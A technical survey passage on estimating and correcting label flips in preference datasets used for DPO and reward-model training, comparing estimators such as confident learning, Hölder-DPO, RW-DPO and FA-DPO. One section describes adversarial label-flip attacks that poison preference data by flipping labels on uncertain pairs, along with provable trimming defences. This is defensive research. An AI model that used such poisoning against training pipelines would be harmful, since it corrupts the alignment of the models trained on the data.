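A developer who only wants the flip rate, perhaps for robust DPO, can choose from several other estimators. They all face a problem described in *Learning Noise Transition Matrix from Only Noisy Labels via Total Variation Regularization* (Zhang, Niu and Sugiyama, 2021). From noisy labels alone, they can recover only the product of the transition matrix and the clean probabilities, and many combinations of the two can give the same product.

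If the flip rate is the same for every pair, any rate from 0 to 1 − q_max can fit the labels perfectly, where q_max is the observed preference on the clearest pair in the dataset. Each rate requires adjusting the clean preference of every pair to match. In the example with 10% flips, the clearest pairs have q = 0.82, so the labels are compatible with any rate from 0 to 18%. Even unlimited data would not narrow this range, so an estimator needs another assumption to pick a value.

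#### Anchor points

The usual assumption is that the data contain anchor points, examples that certainly belong to a given class. For preferences, an anchor point is a pair on which every attentive annotator would prefer the same response. On such pairs p = 1 and the observed preference is 1 − ε, so the share of contrary labels is the flip rate ε. If p is slightly below 1 even for the clearest pair, this estimate is too high by (1 − 2ε)(1 − p).

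Preference datasets probably contain pairs with p close to 1. *CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the user asks to reschedule something to 10 AM and one response changes the time to 2 PM. If the rewards differed by 5, p would be 0.993, and a true flip rate of 10% would be estimated as 10.5%. Developers could also plant pairs with obvious answers among the real ones. It is harder to justify assuming that the flip rate is the same on less obvious pairs.

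Anchor points are also hard to find automatically, because the standard method takes the example to which the model gives the highest probability, and neural networks are often overconfident. On CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues switched 40% of the labels in each class to one other class. They measured error as the average distance between the true and estimated rows of the matrix, on a scale from 0 to 100. The anchor-point method had an error of 39.1, and an estimator that assumed no noise would have had 40.

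#### Total variation regularisation

Zhang and colleagues' own method trains the classifier and the transition matrix together. Among the combinations that fit the labels, it looks for the one whose clean predictions differ most between examples, as measured by total variation distance. With two classes, this distance is the absolute difference between the probabilities the model gives the same class on two examples. Noise pulls predictions together, so the most spread-out predictions should be the cleanest. They proved that the method converges on the right matrix if the sample contains anchor points for every class.

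On the CIFAR-10 task above, the first version of the method had an error of 1.6 and the second had an error of 8.5. But on handwritten digits with the same kind of noise, the first version failed almost completely, with an error of 39.3, while the second had an error of 2.1.

For preference pairs, spreading the predictions as far as possible means choosing the highest flip rate that fits, 1 − q_max. In the second example without flips, the method would set the flip rate to 10%, turning p = 0.9 into 1 and p = 0.6 into 0.625. It would therefore treat every sincere minority vote on the clear pairs as an error.

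#### Selective classification

de Juan, Mazuelas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification*, replace the single most confident example with a group. For each class, they train a selector to accept at least a minimum share of the data while keeping examples with other recorded labels out. The labels in the accepted group then give the noise rates. The selector only has to find a clear group, so the method doesn't need an accurate probability for any one example. On letters and handwritten digits, its error kept falling as the data grew, while the anchor-point method's error levelled off.

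The paper also gives what de Juan and colleagues believe is the first guarantee for a finite sample. For two classes with equal flip rates, the error is, with probability 1 − δ, at most

[2/(1 − 2ε)] × (R + e) + √(2 log(2/δ) / m).

Here m is the number of accepted examples, and R is the smallest share of examples from the wrong class that any selector could achieve at the required group size. The term e allows for an imperfect selector. At 95% confidence, the last term is about 9 percentage points for 1,000 accepted pairs and 3 points for 10,000, so the group must be large for the guarantee to distinguish a 5% flip rate from zero.

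For preference pairs, R is the average share of sincere minority votes on the clearest pairs. More data won't remove this bias unless it includes clearer pairs, and de Juan and colleagues acknowledge that the bias is unavoidable without anchor points. The method resembles the earlier use of Anthropic's calibration results to cap the number of flips.

#### Nearest neighbours

In their study of safety data, Zhu and colleagues avoid anchor points by assuming that similar texts share a true label. They estimate a constant transition matrix from how often the recorded labels of neighbouring examples match. Neighbouring preference pairs, however, may have the same p and still carry different sincere judgements. If their labels match as often as those of two annotators judging the same pair would, the estimator counts all disagreement as error, including disagreement on pairs where the choice is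 close.

The table applies each estimator to the second example, assuming a perfect model and unlimited data.

| Estimator | What it needs from preference pairs | Estimate with no flips | Estimate with 10% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident learning | Pairs that are all equally clear, with no sincere disagreement | 10% | 18% |
| Anchor points | A unanimous pair and an accurate probability for it | 10% | 18% |
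| Total variation regularisation | Unanimous pairs somewhere in the data | 10% | 18% |
| Selective classification | A large group of nearly unanimous pairs | 10% | 18% |
| Nearest neighbours | Similar pairs that always have the same true label | 21% | 27% |

The first four methods give the same flip rate because they all measure contrary labels on the clearest pairs. Their estimates are best read as upper limits, and robust DPO is safer with a rate below them.

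A few trusted labels could narrow the range. Pan and colleagues use such labels to estimate noise rates that vary by example, because they say these rates generally can't be identified from noisy labels alone. But their method scores single responses, and their idea of a clean label doesn't separate flips from minority views. In one of their examples, an annotator who prefers an empathetic reply to a practical one counts as a source of noise if the "true preference" favours the practical reply. Measuring flips would require trusted labels that show what the original annotator meant to choose.

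### Uses on preference data

No published experiment seems to have added known flips to preference pairs and measured how many confident learning finds. In the closest direct use, a product demonstration titled *Use Cleanlab to Improve LLMs*, Mauck and Mueller (2023) ran HH through Cleanlab's commercial software and showed two suspect pairs. In one, the rejected response explained how to make a piñata, while the chosen one only described what a piñata is. They report many more cases where the chosen response describes a subject without answering the question, but they give no error rate and don't explain how the software scored the pairs. If annotators often prefer such descriptions, a shared habit may explain these labels better than random slips do.

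*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* does give rates, using cleanlab on five datasets:

| Dataset | Share of labels flagged |
|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 1.44% |
| HelpSteer | 3.58% |
| UltraFeedback | 6.09% |
| HH | 38.97% |
| SHP | 47.77% |

These rates are for single responses, not pairs, because the paper trains its reward models on single responses. Its count of 321,600 HH examples is about twice the number of comparisons in the dataset, which suggests that the researchers split each pair into one "chosen" and one "rejected" response. A classifier then has to guess whether a response was chosen without seeing the other one. HH and SHP, which comes from votes on Reddit comments, record comparisons. The other three datasets also rate individual responses, and a classifier can predict those ratings much more easily.

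Splitting pairs into single responses can produce apparent errors even when every label is correct. Suppose the quality of each response is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 and annotators always choose the better of two. A response of quality u beats a random rival with probability u, so the best possible classifier gives it probability u of being the chosen one. Both thresholds are then two thirds, and confident learning estimates that 17% of the labels are wrong, although none are. If the classifier can barely tell winners from losers, the estimate approaches 50%. The figures for HH and SHP may therefore reflect the difficulty of judging a response in isolation more than annotators' mistakes.

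The same paper uses cleanlab's estimate to decide how much training data its method, SelectiveRM, should ignore. It tests SelectiveRM on individual ratings from HelpSteer, UltraFeedback and PKU-SafeRLHF, converted to two classes, with 20% of the training labels flipped at random. On HelpSteer, the mean squared error was 0.083 without correction, 0.080 with forward correction, 0.078 with a nearest-neighbour estimate of the transition matrix, and 0.063 with SelectiveRM. The methods ranked in the same order on the other two datasets.

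## Finding flips as outliers: Hölder-DPO

Confident learning uses an ordinary classifier's predictions to look for errors, but the classifier may have learned from those errors. In *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne instead change the training loss so that a label stops affecting the model once the model contradicts it strongly enough. Their method, Hölder-DPO, then uses the trained model to estimate the share of flipped labels and identify them, without trusted labels. It works well when every pair has an obvious answer, but flips on hard pairs don't stand out. Even on clear pairs, the method can't distinguish a flip from a sincere minority label.

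### How far a flipped label moves the model

Hölder-DPO uses a model of the data from robust statistics. A share ε < 1/2 of the pairs comes from a distribution of flipped pairs, and the remaining 1 − ε comes from a separate, clean distribution. The flips may be concentrated on any kind of pair.

The influence function measures how far the best parameters move when a tiny share of flipped pairs enters the data. If θ*(ε) stands for the best parameters at contamination ε, then

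influence = |dθ*(ε)/dε| at ε = 0.

For small ε, flips therefore shift the parameters by about ε times their influence. A loss is redescending if a flipped pair's influence falls to zero as the model's prediction contradicts the pair's label more strongly, that is, as the margin goes to minus infinity.

Fujisawa and colleagues proved that, for DPO and its variants, the influence is proportional to the average gradient of the flipped pairs. One can therefore test a method by checking how much weight its gradient gives to a pair with an extremely negative margin. They tested five methods, including IPO (identity preference optimization), which uses a squared loss to aim for a fixed margin, and Dr. DPO, which reweights pairs to guard against the worst case.

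| Method | Limiting weight of a strongly contradicted label | At an assumed rate of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1 | 1 |
| cDPO | 1 − ε | 0.8 |
| rDPO | (1 − ε)/(1 − 2ε) | 1.33 |
| IPO | Grows without limit | No limit |
| Dr. DPO | Not zero, according to the proof | Not zero |

The paper's proof that Dr. DPO is not redescending contains a mistake. Dr. DPO multiplies a pair's DPO weight by p̂^(1/β′) and divides by the average of p̂^(1/β′), where p̂ = σ(margin) is the probability the model gives the recorded label and β′ is a setting. The proof averages over only the flipped pairs, so the numerator and denominator shrink together. Dr. DPO's actual gradient averages over the whole dataset, where the clean pairs keep the average well above zero. The weight of an extreme flipped pair therefore falls to zero, which makes Dr. DPO redescending. The forward correction and the sigmoid loss from earlier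 sections are also redescending, so the property is less unusual than the paper's abstract suggests.

Hölder-DPO gets the property by changing how training measures the mismatch between model and data. Minimising the DPO loss amounts to minimising the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is very sensitive to data to which the model assigns a probability near zero. Fujisawa and colleagues replace it with the density power divergence, a member of the Hölder family of divergences. This multiplies the influence of a flipped pair by p̂^γ, where γ is a positive number the user chooses. The table shows the effect at the default, γ = 2.

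| p̂ | DPO weight, 1 − p̂ | Extra factor, p̂² | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.045 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.11 | 0.074 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.0025 | 0.002 |

A label that the model strongly contradicts goes from having the largest weight to almost none. But a label on a pair the model is unsure about keeps a substantial weight, whether or not it is flipped.

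### What the loss learns

The exact divergence requires a sum over all possible data, so Fujisawa and colleagues approximate it using only the recorded pairs. The loss for one pair becomes

−(1 + γ) p̂^γ + γ p̂^(1+γ).

At γ = 1, the loss equals the squared error (1 − p̂)², apart from a constant. With many labels per pair, a fully flexible model trained on squared error learns the observed preference probability q, including the effect of the flips, just as it would under DPO. A model trained with a redescending loss can therefore still reproduce the noise. This doesn't contradict the proof, which considers how an extreme pair influences parameters that the clean pairs constrain.

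At γ = 2 the loss is 2p̂³ − 3p̂². The losses for a label and its reverse always sum to −1, so this is a symmetric loss and, like those SymPO uses, it recovers the direction of a preference but not its strength. At the default setting, with enough data and training, the model can match the clean data distribution only on pairs where everyone agrees, although the paper describes the trained model as an estimate of that distribution.

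### Estimating the share of flips and picking them out

If the loss ignores the flips, the model matches only the clean part of the data, which makes up 1 − ε of the total. Fujisawa and colleagues multiply the model by a scale factor, ξ, whose best value should then be close to 1 − ε. The best ξ has a simple formula, but with their approximation it comes out as the average of p̂^γ divided by the average of p̂^(1+γ), which is never below 1. They correct this by multiplying by the average of p̂, which gives

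estimated share = 1 − mean(p̂) × mean(p̂^γ) / mean(p̂^(1+γ)).

If the model gives every clean label a probability of 1 and every flipped label 0, mean(p̂) equals the clean share and the other two averages cancel, so the estimate is exact. The method then sorts the pairs by p̂ and flags the lowest ones, up to the estimated share of flipped labels. Like confident learning, it ranks pairs by margin, but it uses a different cut-off and scores the same pairs it trained on.

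### Tests with added flips

The first test followed Chowdhury and colleagues' film-review experiment, again with 10,000 clear pairs, and flipped between 10% and 40% of the labels at random.

At γ = 2, the estimated share of flipped labels was accurate up to 20% and then levelled off. The next table shows results with 40% of labels flipped. The other columns determine the share of flips found, because the method flags exactly the share it estimates.

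| γ | Estimated share | Precision (flagged labels that are flips) | Share of flips found | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 64% | 40% | 0.90 |
| 2 | 24% | 93% | 55% | 0.94 |
| 4 | 31% | 89% | 69% | 0.94 |
| 6 | 41% | 83% | 86% | 0.96 |
| 8 | 44% | 79% | 86% | 0.95 |

Most of the labels the method flagged were flipped, even though it had no trusted labels to learn from. But its estimate of the share of flipped labels ranged from 24% to 44% depending on γ, and a user who doesn't know the true share can't tell which estimate to believe. Precision is high at the default setting partly because the method underestimates the share and so flags only the most suspicious labels.

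The second test used Golden HH, a version of Anthropic's dataset whose preferred responses come from GPT-4. The estimated share of flipped labels and the precision were nearly perfect for two small language models, Qwen-2.5-1.5B and Phi-2. But a model can solve this task by learning to recognise GPT-4's writing, which makes the correct label clear for nearly every pair.

Hölder-DPO also trained better models than the alternatives. On multilingual conversations with 40% of the labels flipped, a 12-billion-parameter model won 64.7% of comparisons judged by GPT-4 when trained with Hölder-DPO, 62.0% with Dr. DPO and 60.2% with DPO.

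### When flips are not outliers

The estimate assumes that, under the clean model, the average of p̂^γ over flipped pairs is close to zero. Fujisawa and colleagues call this the tail assumption. It means that a model matching the true preferences would assign almost no probability to flipped labels.

How well this holds depends on the clean preference probability, p. If the annotator preferred the more popular response, the flipped label has probability 1 − p under the clean model. If the annotator belonged to the minority, it has probability p. At γ = 2, the average of p̂² over flipped labels is

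p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p).

For unflipped labels, the average is 1 − 3p(1 − p). According to the paper's derivation, the exact formula for ξ counts only a fraction of the flips, equal to one minus the ratio of the two averages.

| p | Average p̂² of flipped labels | Average p̂² of unflipped labels | Part of the flips counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.97 | 99% |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.86 | 94% |
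| 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.73 | 88% |
| 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.44 | 57% |
| 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.28 | 14% |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0% |

The assumption is reasonable for pairs with p above about 0.95. It fails badly at p = 0.6 and completely on a tie.

The formula used in practice has the opposite problem. It equals zero only if p̂ is the same for every pair, so it counts any variation in the model's confidence as contamination. Suppose every label is correct and the model ranks every pair correctly, but gives the recorded label a probability of 0.95 on half the pairs and 0.55 on the rest. The formula's estimate of the share of flipped labels is then 12%.

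Sincere minority labels raise the estimate further. In the example from the last section, half the pairs have p = 0.9 and half have p = 0.6. The table shows the results of applying Hölder-DPO with γ = 2 to 1,000 such pairs, first with a model that predicts every p exactly and then with the best model under the loss, which gives the more popular response a probability of 1.

| Model | True flip rate | Estimated share | Flips among flagged labels |
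|---|---|---|---|
| Knows every p | 0% | 17% | 0 of 166 |
| Knows every p | 10% | 20% | 61 of 201 |
| Best under the loss | 0% | 25% | 0 of 250 |
| Best under the loss | 10% | 30% | 75 of 300 |

The second model flags every label that goes against the majority, whether flipped or sincere. Fujisawa and colleagues accept this in an appendix, where they take the majority opinion as the true target and treat minority opinions as noise. They consider this reasonable for following instructions or removing toxic content, but potentially harmful when the aim is to represent different opinions.

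### The estimate for Anthropic's dataset

Hölder-DPO estimated that about 25% of HH was contaminated even without added flips, the highest share among three datasets. Fujisawa and colleagues say this agrees with earlier findings of noise in HH. The agreement is weak confirmation, because Wang and colleagues' 25% also includes sincere minority labels. Both figures are far above the roughly 4% of clear mistakes that human review suggests.

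Fujisawa and colleagues read some of the flagged pairs and found many in which the model should have refused the prompt but both responses supplied the information. Such pairs are hard cases because they are often close to ties.

Removing the flagged pairs raised the win rate for every method tested, and both DPO and Dr. DPO did better on the cleaned data than Hölder-DPO did on the original data. Hölder-DPO is therefore a useful filter but, as with the labels that Wang and colleagues reversed, the gain doesn't show that the removed labels were errors.

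### One reliability weight per pair

*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, from October 2026, tests more directly how detection depends on the clarity of the pairs. Its method, RW-DPO, gives each pair a reliability weight w between 0 and 1 and models the probability of the recorded label as

w p̂ + (1 − w)(1 − p̂).

This is the forward correction with a separate flip rate, 1 − w, for every pair, where w is the pair's weight. The method uses the label as given when w is 1, ignores it when w is ½ and reverses it when w is 0. One label isn't enough to determine a pair's weight, so the method also penalizes weights below 1, which keeps most of them at exactly 1.

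Training starts with ordinary DPO. The method then divides each margin by a robust measure of the margins' spread. Labels that match the model's ranking, or conflict with it only mildly, keep their full weight. The others lose weight as the conflict grows, and under some settings a weight can reach 0 because the penalty levels off. The method then retrains the model with the new weights and repeats the process.

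In one set of simulations, Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, who developed the method, drew labels from the Bradley-Terry model with rewards linear in a set of features. They then flipped 5% or 10% of the labels, choosing only pairs whose true reward difference was above a minimum. The table shows how often RW-DPO lowered the weight of flipped and unflipped labels.

| Minimum reward difference | p at the minimum | Flips found | False alarms among unflipped labels | Precision |
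|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.82 | 70% | 1.2% | 83% |
| 2.5 | 0.92 | 87% | 1.1% | 87% |
| 3.5 | 0.97 | 95% | 0.8% | 91% |
| 4.5 | 0.99 | 98% | 0.5% | 94% |

The trend matches a limit they proved. If a label is equally likely to be flipped or correct, and the true rewards are known, the lowest possible error rate in telling whether it was flipped is 1/(1 + e^d), where d is the reward difference. That is 18% at d = 1.5 and 1.1% at d = 4.5.

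The clarity of the flipped pairs probably matters more here than the design of the weights. Trimmed logistic regression, an older method that drops the least plausible labels, found 73% to 98% of the flips with a precision of 82% to 97%. Both methods were also tuned on a validation set with clean labels, which developers of real preference datasets rarely have. With a fixed setting that allows full reversal, RW-DPO reversed fewer labels. It caught 27% of the flips at the lowest minimum and 85% at the highest, and at least 98% of its reversals were correct.

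#### Random and content-dependent flips

The simulations with flips on all kinds of pairs measured how well each method recovered the true rewards, not how many flips it found. With random flips, the relative error in the reward parameters, averaged over flip rates from 10% to 40%, was 0.63 for DPO, 0.41 for rDPO, 0.385 for the forward correction and 0.381 for RW-DPO. Most of the gain was in the size of the rewards, because the angle between the estimated and true parameters, which determines how the model ranks responses, was about 22 degrees for both DPO and RW-DPO. In this design, random flips shrink the estimated rewards but don't systematically bias the direction of the parameters.

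A second kind of flip was more common on pairs with high values of a feature unrelated to the true preference. When the features had a skewed distribution, these flips did bias the direction. RW-DPO reduced the relative error from DPO's 0.67 to 0.53, but the angle only from 34 to 32 degrees. At a 40% flip rate, no method recovered the direction, with all angles at about 58 degrees or more. RW-DPO identifies suspect labels using a model first trained on all the labels. If flips that share a pattern bias that model, the correct labels appear to be flipped.

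#### Detection with a language model

Detection was much weaker when Luo and colleagues fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter language model on about 20,000 UltraFeedback pairs with random flips.

| Labels flipped | Flips found | False alarms among other labels | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 31% | 11% | 24% |
| 20% | 31% | 11% | 40% |
| 30% | 30% | 13% | 50% |

Flagging labels at random would give a precision of 10%, 20% and 30%, so the flags carry some information. But as a detector with only two scores, they have an AUROC of about 0.6, barely above the 0.5 expected from guessing. Some of the false alarms may be errors or minority labels already in UltraFeedback. The flips were also spread over all pairs, including hard ones, whereas there were no flips on hard pairs in the simulations with a minimum margin.

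RW-DPO still trained good models. At all three flip rates, a reward model scored their answers higher than those of a model trained by DPO on the unflipped labels in 53% to 55% of comparisons. Finding flips can't fully explain this advantage, since RW-DPO won 53% of comparisons even when no labels were flipped. On held-out preference pairs, RW-DPO's accuracy averaged 63.0% in the runs with flips, below DPO's 65.2%. The guarantees that it finds flips also don't cover the settings used for the language model, which lower the weight of suspect labels but never reverse them.

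### Flips chosen by an adversary

An attacker can avoid looking like an outlier by flipping labels on pairs the model is unsure about. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, therefore don't try to identify the flips. They prove limits on the damage from any choice of up to K flips among N pairs, assuming that the defender knows K and trains only a log-linear model whose parameters stay within a bounded region. In such a model, a flip shifts the pair's gradient by a fixed amount that depends on how much the two responses' features differ, so the defender can calculate the possible damage before training. The paper's main defence removes the K pairs that could do the most damage, whether or not their labels are correct, and a softer version gives those pairs less weight. The trained parameters then provably stay within a fixed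 distance of those from DPO on the full clean data, but this doesn't guarantee an improvement over no defence. Without a defence, K flips can shift the average gradient by at most the sum of the K largest shifts divided by N, and the paper's explicit limit for the trimmed data is that same amount plus two further terms. Trimming has the better guarantee only when removing the K pairs hardly changes what the model would learn from clean labels.

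## Flip rates that differ from pair to pair: flipping-aware DPO

Annotators probably make more mistakes on some pairs than on others, for instance when both responses are long. Xu and colleagues' flipping-aware DPO (FA-DPO) therefore predicts a separate flip rate for each pair from features such as length. In their experiments, it undoes flips that depend on such features far better than methods that assume a single rate. But the experiments contain few hard pairs, and on hard pairs a varying flip rate and sincere disagreement can produce the same labels.

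### What one label per pair can reveal

Even unlimited labels on a pair would reveal only the observed preference probability, q. Any flip rate ε from 0 to 1 − q then fits, as long as the clean preference probability is

p = (q − ε) / (1 − 2ε).

Suppose 70% of the labels on a pair favour response A. The table shows three explanations for this split and what each implies about the 30% that favour B.

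| p | ε | Chance that a label for B is flipped |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 1 |

With a constant flip rate, the clearest pair in the dataset limits the rate for all the others. With pair-specific rates, each new pair adds one known quantity and two unknowns, so more pairs don't help unless some constraint links their rates. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Instance-Dependent Label-Noise Learning with Manifold-Regularized Transition Matrix Estimation*, call this kind of noise unidentifiable without a constraint. Replacing p with 1 − p and ε with 1 − ε also leaves q unchanged, so the 70% split also fits p = 0.1 with ε = 0.75 unless we assume that flip rates are below one half.

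The Bradley-Terry model requires the same rewards to explain every comparison, but this isn't enough to identify flip rates that differ from pair to pair. For example, if a dataset has no flips, doubling every reward and giving each pair a flip rate of p(1 − p), where p is its original preference probability, leaves the distribution of the labels unchanged.

| p with no flips | p with doubled rewards | Flip rate that gives the same labels |
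|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 25% |
| 0.6 | 0.69 | 24% |
| 0.75 | 0.90 | 19% |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 9% |

The second account, in which annotators have firm preferences but make more mistakes the closer the call, is plausible. In the first account, they make no mistakes but disagree more on close calls. One label per pair can't show which account is true, however many pairs the dataset contains.

### How the method works

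FA-DPO computes the flip rate of each pair with a logistic model,

ε = σ(ω · h + ω₀),

where h is a list of six features and the weights ω and ω₀ are learned. The features are the average and the absolute difference of three quantities for the two responses: length, log-probability under the language model, and reward. Swapping the responses changes none of them. Xu and colleagues reason that long or improbable text is harder to judge, and that a small reward difference makes the better response harder to pick out. They call the second quantity perplexity, but their formula uses the log-probability of the whole response, which tends to fall as a response gets longer. It therefore overlaps with length.

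The loss is the forward correction with this rate in place of a constant. If the model gives the recorded label a probability of p̂, training pushes it towards that label with a weight of

(1 − p̂) × (1 − 2ε)p̂ / [(1 − 2ε)p̂ + ε].

| p̂ | ε = 0 (same as DPO) | ε = 0.2 | ε = 0.5 | ε = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0 | −0.12 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0 | −0.30 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.12 | 0 | −0.04 |

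When the predicted flip rate ε is between 0 and 0.5, FA-DPO gives the label less weight. At 0.5 the label holds no information and the weight is zero. Above 0.5 the weight is negative, so training pushes the model towards the opposite label.

Xu and colleagues describe a flip rate of 0.5 as a sign of inherent ambiguity in the preference, and say that the zero weight filters out pairs with low margins. This confuses ambiguity with recording error. On a hard pair with no recording errors, p is 0.5 and ε is 0, and a model that gives each response a 0.5 chance of being preferred still gives the label a weight of 0.5. The weight falls to zero only if the flip model treats the labels on such pairs as random errors, which is one of two explanations that fit the data equally well.

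Training starts with a warm-up of ordinary DPO, because neural networks tend to learn general patterns before they memorise individual wrong labels. It then alternates between updating only the flip model for some steps and updating only the language model for the next steps.

### Two theorems that need each other

The first theorem is that if the flip rates are known and none equals one half, the language model that minimises the FA-DPO loss on noisy labels is the same one that minimises the DPO loss on clean labels. The proof applies Patrini and colleagues' result for forward correction to a separate matrix for each pair.

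Under the second theorem, which concerns the flip model, gradient descent on ω converges to the right weights if the language model already gives the true p for every pair. The squared distance to those weights shrinks by at least a fixed factor at every step. This also requires that the logistic form is correct, the features and weights are bounded, and no feature is a combination of the others.

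The proof requires p to stay at least a fixed distance from one half, a condition missing from the theorem's statement. When p is exactly one half, flipping labels doesn't change their probabilities, so the labels carry no information about the flip rate. Labels on close pairs carry little. At a flip rate of 10%, a label on a pair with p = 0.95 carries about 41 times as much information about the rate as a label on a pair with p = 0.6, even when p is known.

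Each theorem covers learning one model when the other is given, and neither covers learning both at once. This matters in the example with doubled rewards. The original rewards and a flip model with no flips are each the best fit given the other, but so are the doubled rewards and their flip rates, p(1 − p). The only obstacle is that FA-DPO's flip model is logistic, and p(1 − p) isn't exactly a logistic function of the reward difference. A logistic curve can stay within about three percentage points of it, though, so choosing between the two accounts would depend on exactly how the flip rate varies with the reward difference, which nobody has measured.

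### Tests with patterned flips

Xu and colleagues trained Pythia-1B, a small language model, on UltraFeedback and on Golden HH, and two larger models on UltraFeedback alone. They flipped between 10% and 40% of the labels according to the pairs' features and measured accuracy on clean test pairs. The win rate is how often a judge model prefers a model's answers after preference training to its answers before, with ties counting as half. The table shows the results with 40% flips. SimPO is a variant of DPO that needs no reference model.

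| Model and dataset | Measure | DPO | Best other method | FA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B, UltraFeedback | Accuracy | 51.9% | 54.1% (ROPO) | 70.8% |
| | Win rate | 64.4% | 67.3% (ROPO) | 69.8% |
| Pythia-1B, Golden HH | Accuracy | 58.6% | 62.0% (ROPO) | 98.8% |
| | Win rate | 26.9% | 54.1% (rDPO) | 78.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, UltraFeedback | Accuracy | 65.0% | 66.6% (ROPO) | 78.9% |
| | Win rate | 56.1% | 56.1% (cDPO) | 68.5% |
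| Mistral-7B, UltraFeedback | Accuracy | 62.1% | 64.4% (ROPO) | 78.5% |
| | Win rate | 35.4% | 45.0% (SimPO) | 59.0% |

FA-DPO has a large lead in accuracy in every case. Its lead in win rate is clear in three of the four cases, but for Pythia-1B on UltraFeedback it is smaller than the sampling error, since each win rate comes from 1,000 prompts. In Xu and colleagues' plot, the predicted flip rates clearly separate the flipped pairs from the rest.

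The way they made the flips favours this outcome. They drew a random logistic flip model that used the features described above, adjusted it so that the chosen share of pairs had a flip probability of at least 0.8, and flipped the labels of exactly those pairs. The actual flip rate is therefore 1 on those pairs and 0 on the others. This is more like a program that swaps the two responses whenever they are long than an annotator who guesses on long answers and is wrong half the time.

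Flips of this kind follow a rule that a model can learn. A model that learned it perfectly would rank 40% of the clean test pairs backwards and so score 60%, which is close to DPO's accuracy of 58.6% on Golden HH. A method designed to find the pattern can also undo the flips easily. FA-DPO's accuracy on UltraFeedback was even higher with 40% of the labels flipped (70.8%) than with 10% (67.2%).

Xu and colleagues did make the task harder in one respect by giving FA-DPO's flip model only the length features, while the flips they added could depend on all the features. This is a fair test of an incomplete flip model, although the overlap between length and log-probability makes the test less demanding.

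The pairs were also unusually clear. Before adding flips to UltraFeedback, the researchers removed every pair whose two quality scores differed by 0.5 or less, which cut the training set from 61,100 pairs to 42,400. They filtered the test set the same way. The pairs in Golden HH are clear too, because GPT-4's style identifies the winner. These are close to the conditions of the second theorem, with p far from one half and a language model that can learn p before the flips distort its estimate. The results don't show what FA-DPO does to sincere minority labels on pairs of similar quality.

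The warm-up matters a lot, as the second theorem suggests. On Golden HH with 20% flips, FA-DPO reached 97% to 99% accuracy with the warm-up and 77% to 85% without it, compared with 84% for ordinary DPO.

In the runs without added flips, which used the unfiltered training data and all six features, FA-DPO was more accurate than DPO on UltraFeedback (73.1% against 68.2%) but had the same win rate. The higher accuracy might mean that FA-DPO found real label errors, or that it gave less weight to hard pairs, which would help on a test set without hard pairs.

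### Assumptions that tie pairs together

Patterned flips can also hurt a method designed for random ones. Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, trained simulated robots on comparisons from a scripted teacher and flipped labels in several patterned ways. One was to flip the pairs with the closest predicted rewards, a kind of pair that is scarce in the FA-DPO tests. In most settings, RIME, which filters out suspect labels, did worse than a method with no protection against noise. But in a walking task, RIME performed better with flips that depended on the force in the robot's joints than with random flips.

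Instead of a logistic formula, Cheng and colleagues make the weaker assumption that similar examples have similar transition matrices, because people tend to make the same mistakes on things that look alike. They argue that unlimited data should then determine the matrices. It wouldn't for preference pairs, because even a constant flip rate, which satisfies the assumption, can't be identified from one label per pair. Their method first extracts examples whose most probable label it can infer with confidence, then learns the matrices from those. On preference pairs the most probable label is the majority's choice, so every minority label would count as noise.

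Another kind of assumption lets features of the example stand in for extra annotators. Liu, Cheng and Zhang (2023), in *Identifiability of Label Noise Transition Matrix*, proved that for two classes, one noisy label and two informative features identify the matrix for a group of examples that share it. The noisy label and the features must be independent of one another given the true label. *Multi-Label Noise Transition Matrix Estimation with Label Correlations* (2023) proves a similar result for examples with several labels, where the labels for other categories serve as the features.

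With preference pairs, the true label would have to be the annotator's own judgement, and the features are not independent given that label. Suppose the two features are whether response A is more accurate than response B and whether it is better organised. A careful writer produces both qualities, so they are correlated even among pairs where the annotator preferred A. An estimator that assumed independence would mistake this correlation for information about labelling errors.

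### Knowing who wrote each label

If a dataset records who labelled each pair, one can assume that flip rates differ between annotators instead of between pairs. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, give each annotator k a reliability η_k, the probability that their label is correct. For each label the method computes a confidence,

w = p̂η_k / [p̂η_k + (1 − p̂)(1 − η_k)].

This is the same Bayesian calculation as for the best possible detector, but it uses the trained model in place of the true preferences. If an annotator's reliability is 0.9 and the model gives their label a probability of 0.05, w is 0.32. The method then sets each annotator's reliability to the average w of their labels, trains the language model with weight w on the recorded label and 1 − w on its reverse, and repeats.

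Cao and colleagues proved that the reliabilities converge to their true values from any starting value between 0 and 1 if the language model already matches the true preferences and doesn't treat every pair as a tie. The main assumption is again that p is known.

The method measures how well each annotator agrees with the model, without comparing different annotators' answers to the same pair, so it can count unusual taste as carelessness. Suppose an annotator labels pairs on which 90% of people prefer A, but sincerely prefers A on only 60% of them and never makes a slip. The reliability η that fits these labels solves 0.9η + 0.1(1 − η) = 0.6, which gives η = 0.625, so the method would estimate that 37.5% of this person's labels are wrong.

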